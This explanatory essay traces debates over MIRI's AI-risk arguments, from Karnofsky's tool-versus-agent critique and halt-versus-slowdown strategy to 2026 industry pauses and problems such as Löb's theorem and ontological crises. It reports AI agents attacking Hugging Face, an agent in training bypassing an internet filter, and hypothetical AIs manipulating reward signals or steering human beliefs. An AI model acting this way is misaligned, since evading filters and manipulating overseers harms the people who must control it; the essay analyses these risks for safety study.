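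Karnofsky replied that the Institute had overlooked the most ordinary kind of software. Google Maps scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. It doesn't drive the car, and it has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into choosing a particular road. He called this kind of software a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both use the available data to calculate which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool presents it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation.

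He distinguished this from the Oracle that the Institute usually discussed, which was an agent with its own goals inside a box. A tool would have no goals and so would need no box. Supporters had recommended a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon to him as the clearest statement of the Institute's position, but he complained that they simply assumed an AGI would be an agent. If they were wrong, developers could build an AGI as a tool and use it to work out how to build a safe agent, with experiments along the way. The tool might be so helpful that developing a theory of Friendliness beforehand would be unnecessary. He thought that by encouraging people to build agents instead, the Institute was more likely to increase the risk than to reduce it, although he expected that its work would probably have no effect.

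The idea came out of a conversation with Jaan Tallinn the year before, and by 2012 Karnofsky had answers to the usual objections. Some people suggested that a tool would have to act to gather data. He replied that it could work from a fixed set of data and recommend collecting more. Others argued that a race for power would push developers toward agents. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness either, and that security measures against such people would do more good.

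Yudkowsky wrote the main reply, with contributions from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He began by disputing the claim that a planner could score every possible action. Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and nobody could check every possible plan for curing a disease. A useful machine would have to search selectively and invent new methods, which is much closer to original research. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, for which people took about fifteen years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that could solve any position in at most 20. He argued that a machine would have to do this kind of computer science itself to improve on human planning.

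Displaying the answer also creates problems. If a chess program recommends a pawn move, its complete reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a medical AI recommends a sequence of DNA, no human may be able to check that the resulting protein will do what the AI predicts. Its makers could require plans that people understand, but the AI would then be choosing its explanations for their effect on a person's beliefs. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a reader, someone asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI does nothing except reply that he will soon die of it, but he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent, and that the Institute existed to gather people who had it.

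He also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory without human approval, and a trading program can't wait for a human to approve each order. Muehlhauser added that people have incentives to build agents because agents are powerful. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent and destroy the world.

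Both sides were partly right about what developers would do. Programmers built AI models that only produce text, much as Karnofsky's picture suggests, and then connected them to other software so that the models could browse the web and run code. The separation he described was technically possible, but it did not last because people wanted the machine to do the work for them. This is good evidence for the fifth premise as Muehlhauser stated it, since a safe way of using AI offers limited protection when the unsafe way is more profitable and needs only a few extra lines of code. It is also a problem for the Institute, because developers with such incentives may ignore a theory of Friendliness as readily as they ignore advice to build tools.

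### How far behind safety research is

When Muehlhauser wrote that capability research was extending its lead, the Institute was one of very few groups working mainly on the safety of advanced AI. Its 2009 budget was $541,080. Since then, the number of safety papers and the funding available for safety work have grown enormously.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three major machine-learning conferences. A language model classified 2,328 of these papers, or 4.2%, as being about safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

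Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has examined a much wider range of journals and conferences. In April 2024, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported ETO's finding that safety made up only 2% of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used data to the end of 2023, described rapid growth from a very small base, with an especially large jump in 2023. According to ETO's *AI safety*, American organisations contributed to 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and Chinese organisations to 6,772. Over that period the Chinese total grew by 365%, compared with 66% for the American total.

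These numbers support the claim that safety research is the smaller effort, but not the claim that its relative position is still getting worse, at least at the three conferences. Which research finishes first also depends on how much work remains. If every paper represented an equal amount of work, safety research, at 8.3% of the output, would finish first only if it had less than about one eleventh as much left to do as all the other research. Its true share of effort may be lower than 8.3%, because companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research unpublished.

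Charitable funding has grown even more. In September 2026, the funder behind the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, profiled by the charitable grants platform Manifund, said it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2025. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and Macroscopic Ventures was planning to donate $100 million in 2026. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, starts from $410 million a year, about 750 times what the Institute had in 2009. None of these sums includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams or on capability research, so they can't be used to calculate the ratio of safety to capability spending.

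The second half of the premise, that extra effort could change the order, is harder to test. In the conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn said he would like to see practical safety tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour departed from what its makers expected. He admitted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue, and compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, or even before the computer existed. He repeated the comparison in his 2012 post, where he argued that specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any earlier theory would be useless.

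Muehlhauser replied that the Institute did not intend to work blindly on one approach. It wanted a team of specialists who could foresee how a mathematical design would affect things that people value, and who could judge which research was likely to stay relevant. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the Institute was betting on a single kind of AI. But it depends on the team's judgment, and Karnofsky also had doubts about the people involved.

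Karnofsky still saw no accomplishments or endorsements that would impress outsiders, and he thought the staff had published little for a group of their size. Two former employees had stolen $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause set their money aside for other organisations, because withholding it would probably do more for the Institute's mission than giving it. Muehlhauser had read a draft and said he generally agreed with the criticism of the organisation's past competence. In a later reply, he said the Institute had won court judgments against both employees and tightened its financial controls. He explained that the staff had concentrated on building a community because a Friendly AI team would need exceptional mathematicians and at least a few million dollars a year, and they had neither. In October 2013, Karnofsky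 and the staff were still discussing what the Institute should do, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

### Which premises the conclusion needs

Karnofsky's third main objection was that the Institute's scenario required too many specific things to be true. Six steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, are only 26% likely together, while three such steps are 51% likely. Karnofsky rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction justifies a donation, and he noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too. The Institute therefore couldn't rely on the size of the stakes to make up for a low probability, so it matters a good deal which premises the argument can do without.

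The argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A slower transition would still be dangerous if machines came to do most of the world's work and had goals that people did not share. The argument does not depend on the date of 2100 either, although the date affects how soon anyone should start. If human-level AI were certain to take three centuries, safety research would still have to come first, but a donor in 2012 could reasonably have left it to later generations.

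The claim that boxes and oracles only delay the danger affects which safety research people should do. Building a secure box also takes safety research, and researchers would have to finish it before anyone built the first AI that needed a box. If Karnofsky was right about tools, donors should have funded work on tools instead of theories of Friendliness, and they would have had just as much reason to want that work finished in time.

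The argument that safety research must finish first depends on the claim that an AI failure may be irreversible. Aircraft designers have learned a great deal from crashes. If AI developers could recover from their worst failures in the same way, safety research could run a little behind capability research, and the argument would only be a reason to do more safety research.

The argument depends on the claim that advanced AI will be harmful unless people do special work to prevent it. If good behaviour comes automatically with competence, safety research has nothing to contribute. The argument also depends on the claim that work done beforehand will still apply when the AI arrives, and that the people who build it will use the results. This second claim had the weakest support in 2012. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky could describe the kind of expert they wanted to hire, but they could not yet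 point to a piece of safety research that the builders of an advanced AI would be sure to need.

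## Why the authors did not propose halting AI

If safety research might not be ready in time, one remedy is to stop capability research. Muehlhauser and Salamon never proposed this, although they approved of Bostrom's policy, which includes slowing dangerous technologies. They wrote little about their reasons. The Institute's main reasons are in Yudkowsky's earlier *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), written for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited.

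### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people would have to cooperate. A local strategy needs enough talent and money in one place to finish a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, because a single defector can defeat it.

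He usually preferred local strategies. He wrote that a hundred million dollars is hard to raise, but vastly easier to get than global political change. A majoritarian campaign can succeed if its supporters have decades, though he warned that historians write mostly about the movements that had an impact. He advised people against starting such a campaign unless they were willing to devote their whole lives to it, and added that one person's life would not be enough.

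In these terms, speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy. Slowing a dangerous one is majoritarian and difficult, and halting it tends to require unanimity, which Yudkowsky considered impossible. He advised people to estimate how much they could realistically speed up or slow down each technology, then ask which ones they would prefer to see first. Muehlhauser and Salamon's advice follows the same pattern. A small nonprofit could add to safety research on its own but could not stop anyone else's work.

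An example with invented numbers shows why unanimity is hard to achieve. Suppose 50 groups could build a dangerous AI, and each has a 99% chance of respecting a ban in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them respect it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, for one year and 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, for ten years. With a local strategy, extra participants help. If five teams each have a 20% chance of solving a safety problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The calculation is unfair to bans because it ignores how a treaty with inspections would change each group's likelihood of cheating, and because it counts the ban as lost as soon as anyone breaks it, even though a cheat would still have to finish building the AI.

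Yudkowsky thought the number of people who must cooperate also depends on how AI develops. A majoritarian strategy would be enough if no single AI could do catastrophic damage worldwide, since most researchers don't want to build an unfriendly AI and could copy each other's successes. But he expected sharp jumps in intelligence, after which the first AI past some threshold would decide the outcome for everyone. Somebody would then have to get Friendly AI right on the first attempt, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. One team could in principle do this, so the strategy is still local, but he called the technical challenge extreme. If the jumps didn't happen, he thought people could switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the preparation would still have been useful.

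He also described a hopeless case, in which one bad AI could destroy humanity and no good AI could prevent people from building it. Every developer would then have to succeed, forever. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. An AI that limits its own ability doesn't help either, unless it can stop others from building AIs without that limit. By the same reasoning, a thirty-year ban is no solution unless people use the time to make the next attempt safer.

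Yudkowsky thought faster computers did more harm than good, because they reduce the skill needed to build AI without making it any easier to build a Friendly one. He wanted Friendly AI to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it could help people deal with nanotechnology, and he could not see how nanotechnology would make Friendly AI easier. These were judgments about the order in which technologies should arrive, and he did not suggest that anyone could shut down the computer industry.

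### Slowing AI in the texts of 2011–2013

Muehlhauser and Salamon said "disinclination" might delay human-level AI, since people might not want to create their own successors and might act to prevent it. They raised this while estimating when AI would arrive, and did not recommend it as a policy.

In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser compared humanity to a boulder on a mountain peak that must soon roll down one side or another. The outcome might be extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion, or "a stable global totalitarianism that halts scientific progress". He considered the totalitarian outcome unlikely and wrote that he was leaning all his weight toward the controlled explosion. His footnote cites the economist Bryan Caplan's essay on the totalitarian threat.

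Muehlhauser's comparison makes halting AI look harder than necessary. A government could restrict large AI projects and leave medicine, physics and most other software alone. He was also looking for a stable end state, so he had no reason to include temporary measures. But a temporary delay would help if safety research were progressing well and only needed more time.

Ben Goertzel proposed a "Nanny AI" to provide such a delay by holding back more powerful AI until people understood it better. The Institute answered that a Nanny AI would be nearly as hard to build as a Friendly AI. This is plausible, because to enforce a worldwide halt, the machine would need to overpower or outwit anyone who resisted, keep its goal for decades, and then give up control when people were ready. If its makers got any of this wrong, humanity would be living under an unfriendly AI. The makers might not have to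 specify everything that people value, but they would still have to solve much of the control problem before gaining any time.

In a 2009 conference paper on arms control and intelligence explosions, Carl Shulman made a case for states to control AI jointly instead of racing to build it. A race tempts each side to skimp on safety, and every side loses if the winner's AI escapes control. An invented game shows when an agreement might hold. Each of two states values having its own controlled AI at 100, its rival having one at 40, and a catastrophe at 0. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both are careful, 50% if one rushes and 60% if both do. A state that rushes alone has a 90% chance of finishing first. If both rush or both are careful, the chances are even. The table gives the average result for one state.

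| This state's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 | 23 |
| Rush | 47 | 28 |

A state that trusts its rival to be careful scores 63 by being careful too and 47 by rushing. A state that expects its rival to rush does slightly better by rushing. Inspections could therefore preserve an agreement that both sides want. But if the risk from a lone rush were only 20%, rushing against a careful rival would score about 75, and each side would be tempted to cheat even if it fully trusted the other. So how far states can cooperate depends partly on how dangerous their leaders believe the technology to be.

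Later writers have disputed that racing benefits the racers. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that AI developers are visibly racing but argues that going fast is not clearly in their own interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that people who favour racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. Someone who accepts these points would lower the numbers for rushing in the invented game.

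The Institute had not settled these matters in 2012. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser wanted to know how to reduce the risk of an arms race and whether the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government held any lessons. He also asked, "How difficult is stabilizing the world so we can work on Friendly AI slowly?" He would have had little reason to ask this if the Institute had ruled out a long delay. The Institute seems to have thought a halt improbable and left the less drastic options largely unexamined.

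### Halt, slowdown and refusal

Yudkowsky's argument about unanimity is stronger against a permanent, worldwide halt than against a slowdown. In the earlier invented example, safety research (60 units at 2 a year) finishes five years after capability research (100 units at 4 a year). Cutting capability research by slightly more than a sixth from the start would reverse the order, so most developers could carry on at nearly full speed. If the cut began after twenty years, it would have to be more than half.

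The slowdown can also work if some groups cheat. Suppose everyone agrees to stop in year 20, when capability research has 20 units left, but groups responsible for a tenth of the work continue. At 0.4 units a year, they would take another fifty years to finish, while safety research would take only ten. If the agreement comes half a year before AI is due, only 2 units remain, and those groups would finish in five years, while safety research would take five and a half. A few defectors can therefore defeat the slowdown only when the dangerous technology is nearly ready. This is a reason to slow down early, though fewer people are likely to see the need then.

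All these figures assume that safety research continues at its usual speed. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* challenges that assumption, complaining that people who want to slow AI never explain why slower work would be more careful. The only exception it makes is for Yudkowsky's later plan to wait for enhanced human intelligence. The complaint has some merit, because if safety researchers need the newest AI systems for their experiments, slowing the construction of those systems will slow their research too. If both kinds of work slow by half, safety research still finishes after AI development, ten years late instead of five. Advocates of a slowdown therefore need to say what researchers would do with the extra time.

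AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects other reasons people gave for not trying. Some thought it practically impossible to convince AI professors, let alone a large share of humanity. Some thought faster capability work now would make progress smoother later, or that safety researchers would do best to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and finish their work. Others asked whether people were supposed to never build powerful AI, "and die when the Earth is eaten by the sun". This last objection applies to a permanent ban, not to a delay of twenty years. The plan to stop just short of dangerous AI assumes that developers can stop when they have most to gain by continuing.

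A slowdown may also restrict careful developers more than careless ones. A law covering companies that say they are building AGI may bind the ones with safety teams and miss others that describe similar systems as ordinary tools. Development would slow on average, but careless developers would do a larger share of it. Whether such a law makes AI development safer depends on how it defines what it restricts.

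Refusing to help with capability research requires no agreement with others. An individual can turn down a job, and a research group can keep a result to itself. The direct effect is usually small. If a group doing 1% of capability research stops, the total falls from 4 units a year to 3.96, and AI arrives about three months later. Refusal matters much more if the group knows something that others would take years to discover. The Institute's staff had told GiveWell in 2011 that they feared releasing knowledge useful for building AGI, so they already practised this form of slowing, the only one that a handful of people could carry out.

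### Waiting for smarter people

Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, wanted the Institute to consider a delay. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), he observed that cloning or embryo selection could greatly increase the number of geniuses. He suggested investing in these technologies and trying to delay all significant AI work until the children were old enough to research Friendly AI. Justin Shovelain, who circulated a document with a similar argument, told Dai that most of its roughly two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed.

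Yudkowsky had already considered human enhancement in his 2008 chapter. He expected biology to be too slow, regulators to refuse experiments on people, and even geniuses to need years to learn their subject. He compared enhancing a brain to inflating a bird to the size of a 747, and thought building the aircraft would be easier. He thought deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help in only a small range of cases, and would be irrelevant or harmful in a large range. But he admitted that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and wrote that he might switch jobs if somebody found a better method of enhancement.

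Timing was a serious problem for Dai's proposal. Children born in 2013 would be 22 in 2035, so the plan could work only if AI took that long anyway or somebody delayed it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised another objection much later, in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He pointed out that existing geniuses mostly don't work on Friendly AI, and he thought they had done more to advance unfriendly AI. More geniuses would probably speed up everything without changing which kind of AI arrived first.

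Dai's proposal also conflicted with the Institute's own ambitions. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI and added, "'Someone' is us." An organisation that hopes to build the first safe AI has less reason to campaign for a halt. In his 2025 post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argued that the plan was bad even on the evidence of the time, because a small team could not have been sure that it had found every hidden danger, and most of the world would not have trusted it with so much power. He also blamed the plan for drawing DeepMind and OpenAI into the race and for making it harder to get attention for a pause.

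Byrnes doubted the claim about DeepMind. He thought the Institute was likely to have encouraged competitors only by publicising how important advanced AI could be, not by trying to build Friendly AI. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, is said to have come across the idea of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. Both could have happened without the Institute building anything itself. Byrnes also thought Dai had compared the plan with an ideal. By his account, everyone knew the plan was very bad, but its supporters thought every alternative was worse. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a long delay was feasible in 2011, which nobody seriously tried to find out.

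### The Institute's change of course

The Institute eventually adopted the kind of policy it had once passed over. In early 2024, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it had changed its strategy during 2023. Its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Public communication would support that objective, and research would continue, probably as a lower priority.

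Bourgon gave two main reasons. The Institute had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problems in time, and the public was more receptive than its staff had expected. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, appeared in TIME and was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Yudkowsky wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries. He would have liked to exempt AI trained only for biology, but would drop that exemption if it complicated matters at all. Later that year, Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

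If governments would not agree to a moratorium, the Institute wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. This was a smaller request than a halt, and it fit Yudkowsky's earlier advice to look for the latitude that people really have.

One of the Institute's staff dissented in a footnote to the announcement. This person supported a short push on policy but thought research was the Institute's real strength. Over the next one to three years, they expected more benefit from persuading AI companies and scientists than from regulation. A harsher reader predicted that the Institute would fail in politics and discourage people from doing technical work.

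MIRI's *The Problem* set out the extinction argument in 2025. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed, and proposed an international ban on AI research, backed by force. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, they wanted a coalition of states to destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. They wrote that the measures would make little difference to most people's daily lives or to the power of the state. Reason's reviewer called this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and expected a permanent wartime footing. Muehlhauser, one of the Institute's own directors, had earlier taken a version of this objection for granted in his online book, which associated a halt with totalitarian government.

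Yudkowsky had written that majoritarian strategies take decades. When the Institute adopted one, the median forecast among most of its researchers was that AGI was only nine years away. It did so because it had concluded that its local strategy was even less likely to succeed. Bourgon said openly that he thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, and that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. Starting in 2012 would have given the campaign eleven more years, though few politicians would have listened before they had seen a system like ChatGPT.

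The Institute still believed that the order of discoveries matters, but it had changed its mind about which developments anyone could still influence. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, then have the smarter people work out how to make AI safe. This is Dai's order of events, and it is still a form of differential intellectual progress.

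It had also found a narrower target than "AI research". The most capable systems now required large clusters of specialised chips, which inspectors can count more easily than they can monitor ideas. The possible defectors from a treaty on chips are therefore a limited set of companies and states, rather than anyone with a computer. This advantage may not last, because better methods could reduce the number of chips needed. If that number halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 98 after ten years. Byrnes expected superintelligence to need ideas more than computing power, so he expected delay to postpone the danger without removing it. If he is right, the value of a chip treaty depends on what people do before it stops working.

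### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). OpenAI then paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026), and held back its largest planned training run until August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic reported that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

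OpenAI announced a more extensive pause in September, after an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access. The company said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved a model planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

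These decisions show that leading companies sometimes stop for safety reasons, but they are weak evidence that a general halt could work. Each company chose its own pause after something had visibly gone wrong and could end it at any time. Competitors carried on, and Google presented a new flagship model within days of OpenAI's September announcement (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026). The delays were also short compared with what safety research might need. In the invented example, a two-week pause by every developer would give safety research less than 1% of the extra time it needs.

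In February 2026, competition led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor explained that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet a company with a narrow lead, or none, is under the most pressure to neglect safety.

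Calls to go slower also came from inside the companies. NDTV reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to admitting the evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it. A company can admit evaluators alone, so this is a local step in Yudkowsky's sense, but the measures that would slow the whole industry need rivals and governments to agree.

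There was still no such agreement at the end of the month. Meta had delayed one of its own models, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026). The channel with China lets the two governments discuss AI incidents but does not limit what either country may build.

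## The technical and philosophical problems put first

Extra time is useful only if researchers know what to work on. Muehlhauser's December 2011 list of open problems was the Institute's fullest account of what to work on. Besides strategy, the list covers how to build a machine that stays confined or keeps whatever goal its makers give it, and what that goal should be.

In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser repeated four of the technical problems for general readers as examples of safety research. How can an AI rewrite its own decision-making and know that the result is an improvement? How can it keep its goals when its model of the world changes? How can anyone derive a goal from what people want? What should the AI do if nobody has settled the moral questions by the time it exists?

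### The Löbian obstacle

A self-improving AI might rewrite itself many times, and small risks add up. If each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of preserving the AI's goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. The Institute therefore took an interest in mathematical proof, which is far more reliable than ordinary judgment. An AI could refuse any change until it had proved that the changed version would be safe.

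A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this difficult. A consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove the sentence "if this system proves S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. So while a mathematician will accept a result because a trusted colleague has proved it, such a system cannot, in general, prove that whatever it proves is true.

Suppose an AI, the parent, is deciding whether to build a successor. Each acts only when it has a proof, in the same proof system T, that the action is safe.

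1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. The parent does not know which actions these will be. If it could work them all out beforehand, the successor would be no smarter than the parent.
3. To approve the successor, the parent therefore needs a general rule that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
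4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this rule for a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe. If T could prove the rule for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.
5. A reliable T therefore cannot supply the rule, and the parent has to reject the successor.

The successor may have nothing wrong with it. The parent would even reject an exact copy of itself.

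Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be "pressing the red button is safe", and suppose T can prove that if T proves S, then S is true. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then S is true". If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so, and by combining the two it can prove S. By the starting assumption, S is then true. So if T proves L, then S is true, which is L itself. T can carry out this whole argument, so it can prove L, and from L it can prove that the button is safe without using any information about the button.

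An obvious fix is to give the parent a stronger proof system than its successor, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor then needs an even weaker system for its own successor. If the parent starts five levels above T, its successors reach T after five generations. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because every descending series of levels ends after finitely many steps. The weaker systems also prove fewer theorems, so an AI meant to improve itself would get worse at mathematics with each rewrite.

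In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle and some partial ways around it. One uses an endless series of systems, each of which trusts the next under a condition that it can check for any given number but cannot prove for all numbers. This lets a parent trust a successor of equal strength, but in the version that uses ordinary arithmetic with a condition based on standard set theory, the parent also concludes that set theory contains a contradiction. Another method puts an unknown number into the system and reduces it by one for each successor. The agent never learns the number, and an outside observer can assume it is as large as necessary. Both methods show that the obstacle is not absolute, but neither describes beliefs that anyone would want a real AI to have.

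The mathematician Nik Weaver responded in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He suggested allowing the successor to think but not to act, which gave him an easier problem that he could solve. For a self-modifying machine, this might mean barring it from changing some of its own code. That is a sensible precaution, but it gives up some of the self-modification that an intelligence explosion was supposed to involve.

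### Ontological crises

Even an AI that never rewrites its decision-making will revise its beliefs, and its goal may then refer to things it no longer believes exist. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a paper written for the Institute. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. De Blanc imagined an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its makers defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the old definition no longer determines which states of the world are better.

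One way to avoid the crisis is to define the agent's goal by what it observes, such as a reward signal, because its sensors stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the agent's makers care about the world, and the signal only stands in for it. An agent that cares about the signal may learn to manipulate it.

He worked through a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Most people would say it should still go to the right end, although one could argue for the fourth square, since that is where the agent had believed the end was.

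De Blanc looked for a general procedure that would give the sensible answer. His method builds one map from states in the new model to states in the old one, and another in the other direction. With a good pair of maps, either model can reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of moving and what the agent will see. A computer program adjusts the maps to minimize the mismatch. The agent then values each new state according to the old states it corresponds to.

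The best result from ten runs matched the two ends of the corridors almost perfectly. It matched the new second square to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle square to the old second and third with probability about one half each. The rightmost square therefore kept its value of 1 and the others got 0, which fits intuition.

The result is less clear if the agent's original goal was to stand on the second square. The same map would then give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Whether the makers would want the agent to treat the middle square as half a success depends on why they chose the second square, and neither model of the corridor includes their reason. A similar gap could matter a great deal if the goal were to protect people and the AI's new model of the world had no sharp boundary between people and other things.

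De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many states. He hoped others would find a better method, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their beliefs change.

### Inconsistent wants and moral uncertainty

Keeping a goal intact is useful only if the goal was good to begin with. The natural source for a good goal is what people want, but people often want inconsistent things. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give tea a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than juice, and juice a higher number than tea. Psychologists have found many real choices that violate the rules of utility theory. Economists had ways to infer preferences from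 choices, but Muehlhauser noted that these covered only a narrow range of preferences, such as those needed for a particular decision-support system.

Value extrapolation tries to get around inconsistent preferences by asking what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Yudkowsky proposed a version, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. Someone who prefers juice to tea, tea to coffee, and coffee to juice might notice the inconsistency and give up one of the three preferences. Giving up the first makes tea the favourite, giving up the second makes coffee the favourite, and giving up the third makes juice the favourite. More thought removes the inconsistency without settling which drink the person "really" wants, because the result could depend on which preference they happened to reconsider first.

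Extrapolating everybody's values is harder still. Muehlhauser asked whether different people's values would converge, whether the AI needed to consider every human, what counts as a human, and why other animals should be left out. He wrote that nobody had a plausible algorithm for extrapolation, and that philosophers had mostly succeeded in showing that certain approaches fail.

Since these questions might still be open when somebody builds a powerful AI, he also wanted a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty. Following the most probable moral theory ignores all the others. Averaging across the theories requires a common scale, and a theory on which some outcome matters enormously could then dominate the average even if it is very unlikely to be true.

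Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. If theory X has 60% of the seats and theory Y has 40%, X's delegates would win every ordinary vote. Bostrom therefore had the delegates negotiate as if their chance of winning a vote equalled their share of the votes. For example, there might be two decisions, with X's delegates valuing a win on the first at 10 and on the second at 2, and Y's delegates valuing them at 2 and 10. Without a deal, X's delegates could expect 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 and Y's could expect 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. If they agree that X's delegates will decide the first and Y's the second, each side gets 10.

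The delegates can make this trade without a common scale for the two theories, because each delegate compares the options only by their own theory. But someone still has to choose which theories get seats and how many, and delegates in a larger parliament could make many different deals. People can use the model to act before the moral questions are settled, if they can already put rough probabilities on the answers.

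### From philosophy to mathematics

MIRI (2013) called extrapolating human values a "philosophy problem", so confusing that nobody could yet state it crisply, and getting past Löb's theorem a "math problem". The Institute hoped that people would eventually clarify all its philosophy problems into math problems. Muehlhauser had similarly written in 2011 that defining each problem was part of the problem.

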